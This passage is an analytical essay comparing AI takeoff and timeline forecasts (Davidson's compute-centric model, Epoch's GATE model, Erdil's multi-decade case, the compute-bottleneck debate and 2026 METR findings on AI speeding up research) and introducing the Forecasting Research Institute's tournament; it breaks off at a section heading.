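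Davidson also assigned some tasks permanently to inputs other than people and AI. These inputs are machines and equipment or, in software research, the chips that run experiments. His "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers with no additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, but would speed up hardware research a hundredfold.

### Davidson's takeoff estimates

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson and Epoch's engineers ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median takeoff fell to about three years, partly because many runs used a smaller gap than his best guess, and partly because AI research might be easier to automate than other work. He then used his judgement to adjust the results for what the model leaves out.

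| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Model, AI research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, whole economy | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Davidson's own view, AI research | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compared such a takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, where a continuous slope doesn't make the descent safe. The next stage could be even faster. Davidson thought AI would probably take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at all cognitive tasks to far surpassing them. By then there would be enough AI workers to multiply the labour in software research more than tenfold, so software efficiency might double within a month. He thought software would more likely than not keep improving faster and faster without more chips, though costly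 experiments or harder problems could prevent this.

The model's median date for full automation was 2043, while Cotra's framework gives 2053 for the same milestone. Full automation is more demanding than her definition of transformative AI, so Davidson slightly adjusted her distribution of compute requirements but otherwise kept it. The ten-year difference therefore comes from the rest of his model. In a typical run, AI speeding up its own development accounts for about six years and faster growth in spending for about two. Davidson also kept Cotra's cautious assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, although most measurements showed a doubling every one to two years. A faster rate would have brought the date forward by another two to five years.

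Davidson listed several weaknesses in the model: it does not treat training data as a separate input, assumes no delay between developing AI and using it, and relies on what he called "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes after people recognize AI's potential. Its results are most sensitive to the total compute requirement and the size of the gap, both of which are largely guesses.

### Epoch's part in building the model

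Davidson thanked Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch for writing the model's code and creating its interactive version. Epoch also supplied the mathematical description, and its researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu commented on the report.

The central argument seems to be older than Epoch. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, someone heavily involved in the engineering recalled that Davidson had the basic model in a spreadsheet by December 2021, four months before Epoch's launch. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering criticism and testing the results. Epoch's engineers were implementing an argument that he, the funder's analyst, had already worked out. Epoch's staff knew that argument in detail by the time they designed GATE, and Sevilla and Roldán worked on both models.

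### The odds of explosive growth

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson had studied the related question of whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, about ten times as fast as today. He argued that growth had accelerated over the centuries because a larger population produced more ideas, better technology raised output, and higher output supported a still larger population. That loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI that could replace workers would restore it, because an economy can turn extra output into more AI workers.

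At Epoch, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, with support from Open Philanthropy and comments from Davidson. They summarise Davidson's conclusion as a tentative 30% chance of explosive growth this century if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. On that summary, the gap between the two estimates is wider than it looks, because Davidson's assumes that the AI is developed, while theirs also allows for the chance that widespread automation never happens. For example, if they had given widespread automation a 75% chance, even odds of both events would imply a 67% chance of explosive growth once automation had happened.

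They gave three arguments for explosive growth. The one closest to Davidson's concerns ideas. If AI can do the work of people, investment can increase every input to production, and part of the extra output pays for research that makes all the inputs more productive. Growth then accelerates as long as

β + λ/φ > 1,

where β measures how much output rises when all the physical inputs increase, and λ/φ how much technology improves when research spending does. A β of 1 means that doubling the inputs doubles output. Economists have estimated λ/φ at about 0.32 for the American economy, so β needs only to exceed 0.68. Davidson had also argued that this condition is easy to meet, even if ideas keep getting harder to find.

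Explosive growth might not need new ideas at all. In a simple model with fixed technology, the economy grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of adding one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost at $15,000, using 2023 chip prices and Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough, and many countries have saved that much. If the brain does 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which Carlsmith also thought possible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save its entire output. Cheaper chips would lower the bar again, but the uncertainty about the brain is large enough to decide the result at 2023 prices.

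The remaining argument is that AI could cause a one-off jump in output. If AI makes 90% of tasks almost free and people move to the other 10%, output could rise a hundredfold under a moderate assumption about how tasks substitute for one another. Growth would exceed 30% a year if this rise took less than about 17 years. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this the least robust of the three arguments, since the rise could be spread over a longer period and nobody knows how many tasks would remain.

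They also assessed nine objections and considered none decisive. They judged that regulation was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have strong economic and military reasons to use AI. As a precedent, they cited England, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting machinery. Smugglers got around the bans, and England repealed them by the 1840s. Land and energy will eventually limit growth, but the world could use about 100 times as much built-up land and 1,000 times as much energy as it does now.

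One of the more serious objections is that people may not trust AI with important decisions. If a quarter of tasks stay with humans, and other work is a poor substitute for them, even unlimited AI raises output only eightfold. An economy growing 30% a year would grow that much in eight years, so a slower transition would never reach the 30% threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu thought both conditions were pessimistic. They also warned against treating the objections as independent, because several depend on the same uncertain measure of how well tasks substitute for one another.

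Epoch's researchers answered the objection that automation will be too gradual by citing Cotra's and Davidson's reports, which don't support a very wide gap between the first economic effects of AI and full automation. Even a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the widest they thought plausible, would take at most 30 to 40 years to cross. They were therefore more confident than Davidson in explosive growth, partly because of Open Philanthropy's own research. Their conclusion made AI look more consequential, so it did little to weaken Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding work on AI.

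### How GATE works

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) designed the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) to let economists and AI researchers test their assumptions in the same simulation. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute. This lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of the added output is invested in more chips and research.

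With the default settings, the world's output in each year is

output = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35.

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and T combines all the tasks that people and AI perform. A is general productivity, which GATE holds constant. Users can add land or another resource that investment can't increase, but the default model doesn't include one.

The tasks in T are complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. When AI can do a task, AI workers add to the people doing it. In the default version, people move freely from automated tasks to the rest. If AI automated half of all tasks and had unlimited workers for them, T would rise nearly sixfold, compared with eightfold under Davidson's assumption about substitution. Until capital caught up, output would only triple. Users can also choose a version in which no one ever changes tasks, so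 the work that AI cannot do limits growth much more.

A hypothetical planner makes the investment decisions. Each year it divides output among consumption, chips, other capital, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI and running it. It maximizes the total value of people's consumption over the whole simulation, discounting future consumption by 5% a year. Expanding the stock of chips quickly is expensive, because the cost rises steeply with the speed of expansion and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The planner normally knows exactly what its investments will achieve, but optional settings make it unsure how far automation can go, or make it undervalue research as companies do when others share the benefits.

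How much AI can automate depends on effective compute. By default, automating every task requires about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP. AI does 10% of tasks at the start, and its share begins to rise at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. From there, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 percentage points, so the share reaches 32% at 10³² FLOP and 62% at 10³⁴.

A model that uses more compute on each task can match one that was trained with more compute. Under GATE's defaults, this extra compute can replace up to about a 300-fold increase in training compute. A training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP could then be enough to automate every task, though the hardest tasks would take a lot of compute to run. Davidson had allowed for the same trade-off and thought it might reduce the training compute needed by one to three orders of magnitude.

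The supply of effective compute depends on the stock of chips and the efficiency of software. At first, software efficiency doubles about once a year and the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. Research spending raises both, but each improvement makes the next one harder, and progress slows further as each approaches its ceiling. By default, hardware can reach 100,000 times its starting level and software 10,000 times.

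### GATE's results and limits

For each year, GATE projects output, investment, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks automated. Its main use is to compare scenarios, but it also implies a date for AGI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, puts that date at 2034 with median parameters.

GATE holds general productivity constant, so growth comes from adding AI workers and capital. Growth can accelerate while AI takes over more tasks, but it tends to level off once AI does all of them. The model leaves out the increasing returns to ideas that Erdil and Besiroglu had put first in their 2023 review. Including them could make consumption grow without limit, which would make the planner's calculation difficult. *GATE* acknowledges that the omission may make its growth estimates too low.

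Other simplifications probably make automation too fast. GATE ignores shortages of training data and treats physical tasks the same as mental ones, although robots have progressed more slowly than software. It also leaves out competition between companies, so it can't predict wages, prices or interest rates. Training runs may also be unable to get large enough. Epoch researchers had calculated that moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. GATE's smallest run capable of full automation is within that range, at about 10³⁰ physical FLOP, even after software reaches its default ceiling.

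### The two models compared

| Assumption | Davidson's takeoff model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute for full automation | About 10³⁶ FLOP, from Cotra | About 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, from Cotra |
| Tasks included | Cognitive | All |
| Gap between partial and full automation | About 4 orders of magnitude | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Investment | Set by hand, faster after the world "wakes up" | Chosen by a planner |
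| Work done by AI in research | Modelled task by task | Only research spending modelled |
| Initial doubling time of software efficiency | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research spending | 1.25 | About 0.44 in the long run |

Much of GATE's framework comes from Open Philanthropy. Its rule for turning compute into automation follows Davidson's idea of a FLOP gap, and its estimate of the limit of chip technology uses his method. The total compute requirement comes from biological anchors. *GATE* cites Cotra for both the central value and the range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, although Epoch had published its own alternative, the Direct Approach, two years earlier.

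GATE reuses Cotra's number, but that number assumes the algorithms of 2020, while GATE counts effective compute from 2025. Algorithmic progress between those years should have reduced the requirement, by about 140-fold at the rate Epoch estimated for language models. But GATE's requirement covers physical as well as cognitive work, which may well take more compute. The range is wide enough for both corrections, but the central value doesn't account for either.

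GATE's planner is a clear improvement on Davidson's investment schedule. Davidson's model takes as inputs when people will recognize AI's importance and how much they will spend, whereas GATE derives spending from expected returns. But a planner who knows those returns in advance and acts for everyone's benefit is a poor model of competing companies, so GATE is better at showing what investment would be worthwhile than at predicting what will happen.

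The more important difference is that in Davidson's model, AI directly speeds up its own development by taking over research tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes GATE as working the same way, but the only research input in GATE's equations is money. AI affects research by making the economy richer and giving the planner reason to invest more. Users can imitate automated research by raising the return on research spending, but the default return is low because Epoch assumed that doubling the spending produces much less than twice as much research.

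Epoch's ceiling on software improvement also limits how far such feedback could go. Davidson compared the compute required for full automation with Cotra's estimate of the compute one brain uses in a lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves room for about a trillionfold improvement. GATE's default ceiling is ten thousandfold, an estimate Epoch called highly speculative, with a range from 50-fold to 100 million-fold. Under that default, software alone could not close a gap of six orders of magnitude, however quickly AI did the research.

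These choices didn't lead Epoch to a later date. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model with his original settings predicted AGI in 2040, six years later than GATE's date. Compute has since grown and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer data on both, the model's median falls to the late 2020s or early 2030s, slightly earlier than GATE's. Much of the original difference therefore seems to come from two years of new data rather than a different theory of how AI develops.

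GATE is best understood as a revision of the funder's framework. Epoch kept the compute requirement and the gradual automation of tasks, but replaced the investment rule and simplified how research is modeled. Davidson had revised Cotra's model in much the same way, and his post about the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes his framework as inspired by hers. The treatment of research bears on whether AI can rapidly improve itself without more chips, so Epoch's change to it could have become a real contradiction. But Epoch justified the change as a way to keep the model simple, and did not use GATE to argue that Davidson was wrong. Erdil, who started the GATE project, argued separately against a software intelligence explosion.

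## Ege Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in Epoch's newsletter on 26 April 2025, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home. He gave a 30% chance that this would happen within ten years. His median date, around 2045, is earlier than Cotra's first median, later than her revised one, and about eleven years later than the date implied by GATE, although each forecast uses its own milestone.

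He also put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI software research and each advance speeds up the next without matching growth in chips, at only about 10%. Davidson had thought in 2023 that software would more likely than not keep accelerating this way. Erdil therefore disagreed with Open Philanthropy's research much more about how AI progress might speed up than about when the change would come.

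### Remote wages and NVIDIA's revenue

Erdil argued that nobody knows how to measure how far AI is from taking over most work. He was responding to people who expect this within a few years, who often reason that models have improved a great deal in five years and can't have far to go. No benchmark tracks how much remote work AI could automate, and extrapolating from the share of American income that goes to workers would give a timeline of a century or more. He thought revenue was the most reliable trend, and he chose that of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells to large technology companies as well as AI developers.

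Erdil used the value of all remote work as the end point of the extrapolation. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the same share elsewhere would bring the total to $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs.

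Erdil assumed that NVIDIA's revenue growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled. This put his forecast between two simpler extrapolations. If revenue kept growing at a constant percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. Since early 2023, however, it had grown by a roughly constant amount, with annualized revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic. He used the internet industry as a precedent for slowing growth. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice more since 2000.

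Seven doublings take revenue from about $160 billion to $20 trillion. If the first takes a year and growth then slows by 30% with each doubling, all seven take 26 years. The exact rate of slowdown matters, although Erdil wrote that it did not because any slowdown would put full automation decades away. A slowdown of 15% per doubling gives 12 years, and it takes about 25% to reach 20 years. One boom that ended in a crash is not much evidence for choosing between these rates.

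Critics also questioned the choice of NVIDIA. A reader of Sharmake's repost on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, pointed out that chip sales measure what companies spend on AI, not how much work they get out of it. Another critic preferred to use the revenue of AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. If those companies keep a tenth of the value they create, $20 trillion of automated work would bring them $2 trillion, which they would reach in a little over four years at that rate. This critic put the chance of full automation within ten years at 65–70%, about twice Erdil's figure. Extrapolating revenue can therefore give anything from four years to 250, depending on which companies are chosen and how their revenue is projected.

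Spending on AI has grown quickly since the essay. Erdil put spending on NVIDIA's chips at about $100 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI later reported that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because capital spending also includes buildings, power equipment and other companies' chips. If spending on NVIDIA's chips had doubled each year for two years, it would have reached $400 billion, or 40% of the larger total. On the linear trend, it would have reached about a quarter of that total. The newer figure is consistent with either trend. Epoch's analysis does support Erdil's general expectation of a slowdown. The leading AI developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and once they have most of them, they can grow only as fast as total production.

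### Computing power and human brains

Erdil also reached 20 years by comparing AI with the human brain. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the people it replaced. The middle of Carlsmith's range for one brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which comes to about 10²⁵ for eight billion people. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data centre chips had a combined capacity of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equal to that of four million people.

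If chips keep improving at their recent rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 20 years. Erdil then allowed for $10 trillion a year of spending on data centres, which he called enormous:

3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × $10¹³ per year ÷ 3 × 10⁷ seconds per year ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP per second.

This is about ten times the estimate for all human brains. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for each brain, the margin disappears.

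The gap may close sooner than that. The total at the end of 2024 was about 2,000 times too small, but the gap would close in eight years if raw computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch measured in 2026. Erdil would presumably reply that spending can't keep rising so fast, since it is already within a factor of ten of his $10 trillion.

Erdil expected AI's advantage over people in speed and cost to shrink as it took on harder work, whereas many people assume that once AI can do a task, it soon does it far faster and more cheaply than a person. He based this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse, because evolution has already optimized the brain for some tasks. By his figures, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and a thousand times faster at translation, but less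 than ten times faster at research with a tool such as OpenAI's Deep Research. AI companies also earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a leading AI chip with roughly the computing power he attributed to a brain. That revenue was close to the world's average output per person and had not risen since the release of ChatGPT, although models had become much more capable.

The comparison with output per person is weaker than it looks because the market price of computing power reflects what chips cost to make as well as what they can do. One critic noted that a brain's worth of computation rents for about $2 an hour, less than most American workers earn. Price evidence since the essay is mixed. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that AI at a fixed level of performance was getting 13 times cheaper each year. But Erdil's claim was about the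 hardest tasks that AI can barely do, which can stay expensive while everything else becomes cheap.

Another objection was that Erdil's calculation spreads computing power evenly over the whole workforce. Companies can already pay more to run a model over ten times faster. If fast, exceptionally capable AI is worth much more in a few fields, such as AI research, companies will use their chips there long before they have enough to replace every office worker. A reader who defended Erdil replied that he didn't expect AI to be much faster or smarter than people when it first automates remote work. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI can transform research before it transforms everything else.

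### Broad automation instead of research

A month before the essay, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had helped create the Direct Approach, published *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* with Epoch AI. The article responded to the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had all described scientific research as a main channel for AI's benefits.

Erdil and Barnett began with how much research contributes to growth today. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. According to government estimates, research paid for by private firms accounted for 0.2 percentage points of this. Adding publicly funded research brings the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of productivity growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and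 the spread of existing knowledge. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on researchers' labour, so companies have far more to gain from automating ordinary jobs.

One objection is that these statistics understate the value of research, because inventors don't capture the full benefit when other firms copy their results. Erdil and Barnett answered that even if research caused all the productivity growth that equipment and labour can't explain, a given percentage increase in research spending would raise output only half as much as the same percentage increase in labour.

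They accepted that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they denied that this would be its most valuable use. They expected AI to spread through ordinary jobs over years or decades, with large disruptions to employment well before any explosion in science or technology. This matters to a safety funder because governments and voters would have time to react. In the scenario that worried Davidson, AI could become far more capable inside a few companies while most people's working lives had hardly changed.

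However, the value of research to the American economy since 1988 is weak evidence about AI research in particular. Unlike medical or agricultural research, AI software research improves the systems that do the research. Erdil and Barnett recognized this exception and tried to show that the feedback would fail, as did Erdil in the later essay.

### Is research easier to automate than other work?

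A software intelligence explosion requires AI to automate AI research while it still can't do most other jobs. Erdil thought this unlikely because research involves much more than writing code and reasoning about results. In the March article, he and Barnett examined an official list of 14 medical scientists' tasks. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The others involved laboratory equipment, tissue samples or coordinating long projects with other people. They then had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern.

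Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research. They handle toxic samples, which AI would need robots to do, while AI researchers work almost entirely on computers. Both jobs do require managing long, untidy projects, and this is the part of the argument that matters. Critics replied that AI could take over AI research early even if the work isn't intrinsically easy for it, because AI companies will try to automate it first, and they know more about it and have more data on it than on any other job.

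Data might still hold back wider automation. Today's methods need so many examples that a developer might have to record people doing millions of tasks in every occupation, which could take years or decades. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, looked for such bottlenecks and concluded that they probably wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating.

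### Does research need more chips?

Erdil argued that even a vast number of automated researchers would soon run out of chips for their experiments, because testing ideas in AI means training models. He and Barnett thought a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if research needed only ideas, but they considered that assumption most likely wrong. They noted that, of the fields they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress, each increasing three- to fourfold a year. They took this as a sign that experiments matter, but admitted that it couldn't show how far clever researchers might do without them.

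Tom Davidson had by then moved from Open Philanthropy to Forethought. He answered the March article in April 2025, three weeks before Erdil's essay, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He began by putting the objection into a standard economic formula:

speed of progress = (½ Kᵨ + ½ Lᵨ)^(1/ρ), where Kᵨ and Lᵨ stand for K and L raised to the power ρ.

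K is computing power, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The parameter ρ describes how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, progress cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. Economists usually report this substitutability as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ).

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress with today's chips |
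|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

Erdil and Barnett had no estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they used 0.7, an estimate for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. An elasticity that low would limit how much AI research could accelerate, and each new idea is also harder to find than the last, so an intelligence explosion would end early.

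Davidson gave several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. Economists estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making each one cleverer or faster. Davidson cited a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Over longer periods, firms also reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, which brings estimates of ρ closer to zero, and fast-thinking AI might do this reorganizing in days or weeks.

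His most direct reply was that chips are useful only because they run experiments. If better algorithms halve the computation an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so the supposedly fixed input grows too. Software progress also hasn't slowed, even though developers can run fewer experiments close in size to the largest models than they could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. This is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size count.

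Another problem is that the formula treats today's balance of researchers and chips as the natural starting point. In a world with all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person, the same formula with a ρ of −0.4 would imply that no number of geniuses could make progress more than six times faster. An ordinary AI company would obviously do far better than that. The manufacturing estimate therefore can't show how far above the present rate the ceiling lies.

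Davidson thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, chips would hardly limit the early stages of an explosion but might well stop it later. He tentatively gave a 10–40% chance of software improving by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware, and wrote that he wasn't sure whether he disagreed with Epoch's overall conclusion.

Their definitions are quite similar. Erdil gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, software would progress at ten times its usual speed for at least a few months while the stock of chips at most doubled. If software normally improves threefold a year, ten times that speed is an improvement of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000-fold, a year, which is nearly five orders of magnitude. Davidson required the improvement to continue for longer but set no deadline. Erdil's estimate is at the bottom of Davidson's range. Both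 men call their evidence weak, and Erdil wrote that his own arguments against an explosion "are not very strong".

Later work has tried to replace borrowed estimates with data on AI. The usual measure is the return to research, or how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, data on AI developers suggest that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input. Automated researchers can increase only the other third, which cuts the effective return by a factor of about three and puts it below 1. This supports Erdil even without a hard ceiling. The article's main proposal was to estimate these numbers through experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets,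 rather than infer them from history.

### Do better algorithms work only at scale?

Erdil had helped measure algorithmic progress at Epoch, and he had come to doubt what the measurements meant. They are based on the assumption that each improvement reduces the compute needed for every training run by the same proportion. Erdil argued that the most important innovations help only in very large runs. If training compute grew more slowly, much of the apparent progress in software would slow too, no matter how many researchers AI could supply.

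*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes the best evidence for this. Researchers compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older kind of network, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP, they estimated that all the improvements studied had together raised efficiency more than 20,000-fold. Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. On this account, ten years of apparently steady invention consisted mostly of a handful of ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew.

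The largest run in these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the headline figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and developers might be able to improve it without larger runs. For example, capabilities had risen over the previous year with little growth in training compute.

The same article also gives a reason to think an explosion more likely. Earlier estimates of the return to research were based on software becoming three times as efficient each year. The article's author now thought the figure was around ten, with a range from two to fifty, which implies a higher return. Weighing this against the dependence on scale, the author considered an explosion less likely than before and put the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. This is again close to Erdil's figure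 and within Davidson's range.

### The evidence of 2026

Two reports from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, have since tested parts of the argument. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long people took to do the same tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated this measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original results had shown the time horizon doubling every four months, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

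The gains are clearest in work such as coding, where a computer can check the results. Newsroom America describes how METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This is the pattern Erdil predicted when he warned against judging AI by coding and reasoning, but the gap is narrowing. METR rated recent models as borderline at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly inadequate. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

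METR's other report is more relevant to the essay. From August to October 2026, its staff studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

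Erdil had written that he didn't expect "substantial acceleration of existing economic or algorithmic progress trends" until AI had automated much of the economy. If METR is right, this prediction has failed, because AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at a leading developer while most people still do their own jobs. His 10% forecast has not failed, because a doubling is far short of a tenfold acceleration and Anthropic was adding chips at the same time. The doubling doesn't refute his argument about bottlenecks either. Even with the manufacturing estimate, the ceiling is six times today's speed, so a doubling is possible under nearly every value of ρ that economists have proposed.

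The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. It falls to a factor of 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and much of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

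In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's estimate of how much AI contributed. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Once Tadepalli accounts for this, AI's share of the increase falls below half. With METR's share, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and with Tadepalli's, less than 1.45 times. The rest of the acceleration came from hardware that software can't supply, which is a version of Erdil's point about experiments.

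Others revised their forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had thought it very unlikely that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and even their most aggressive model gave it less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI in 2027 that can replace a company's entire research staff, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Erdil expected the automation of remote work, a similar category, to take until about 2045. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had probably already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

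### Whose view it was

Epoch AI published both articles but did not adopt their conclusions. It describes posts in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, as their authors' opinions and not necessarily its own. Erdil wrote that many of his colleagues expected full automation much sooner than he did.

Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author on several Epoch studies, was closer to his view. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), a podcast released nine days before the essay, both men gave dates of 2045 or later and doubted that an intelligence explosion was plausible. Barnett agreed with Erdil about broad automation, but in a debate between the two, he expected AI to transform economic growth in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 or more.

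A safety funder might be expected to discourage Erdil's conclusion, because it makes the danger look more distant and more gradual. He published it almost three years after Open Philanthropy's first grant to Epoch. But he was leaving Epoch at the time to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so any loss of funding would have affected his former colleagues. The 2026 article that put the chance of an explosion at about 15% is better evidence on whether Open Philanthropy's funding discourages such conclusions. Its estimate was nearly the same as Erdil's, and its author thanked Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, for feedback on it.

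## The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

Erdil thought AI would need about 20 years to automate remote work, but he expected it to transform the economy after that. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance of arriving by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, tests ways to make forecasts on important questions more accurate. Open Philanthropy recommended large grants to it soon after the tournament ended, and later gave it a prize for the results.

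### How the tournament worked

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters, and his research team recruited participants through a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. They wanted forecasts about AI, biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war over periods from less than three years to more than thirty, along with written arguments good enough to change other people's minds.

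The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one of the four threats or on existential risk in general. Accounts differ on whether there were 80 superforecasters or 89. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives 80, along with 89 experts. The difference hardly affects the results, which are medians for each group.

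*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's procedure. Participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions, many of which had several deadlines. They then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this.

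The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. They also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments. The institute wanted to learn whether skill at predicting other people's views is an early sign of reliable long-range judgement. But reciprocal scoring rewards a participant who correctly guesses a mistaken consensus as much as one who correctly guesses a sound one.

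### Forecasts of AI timelines and risk

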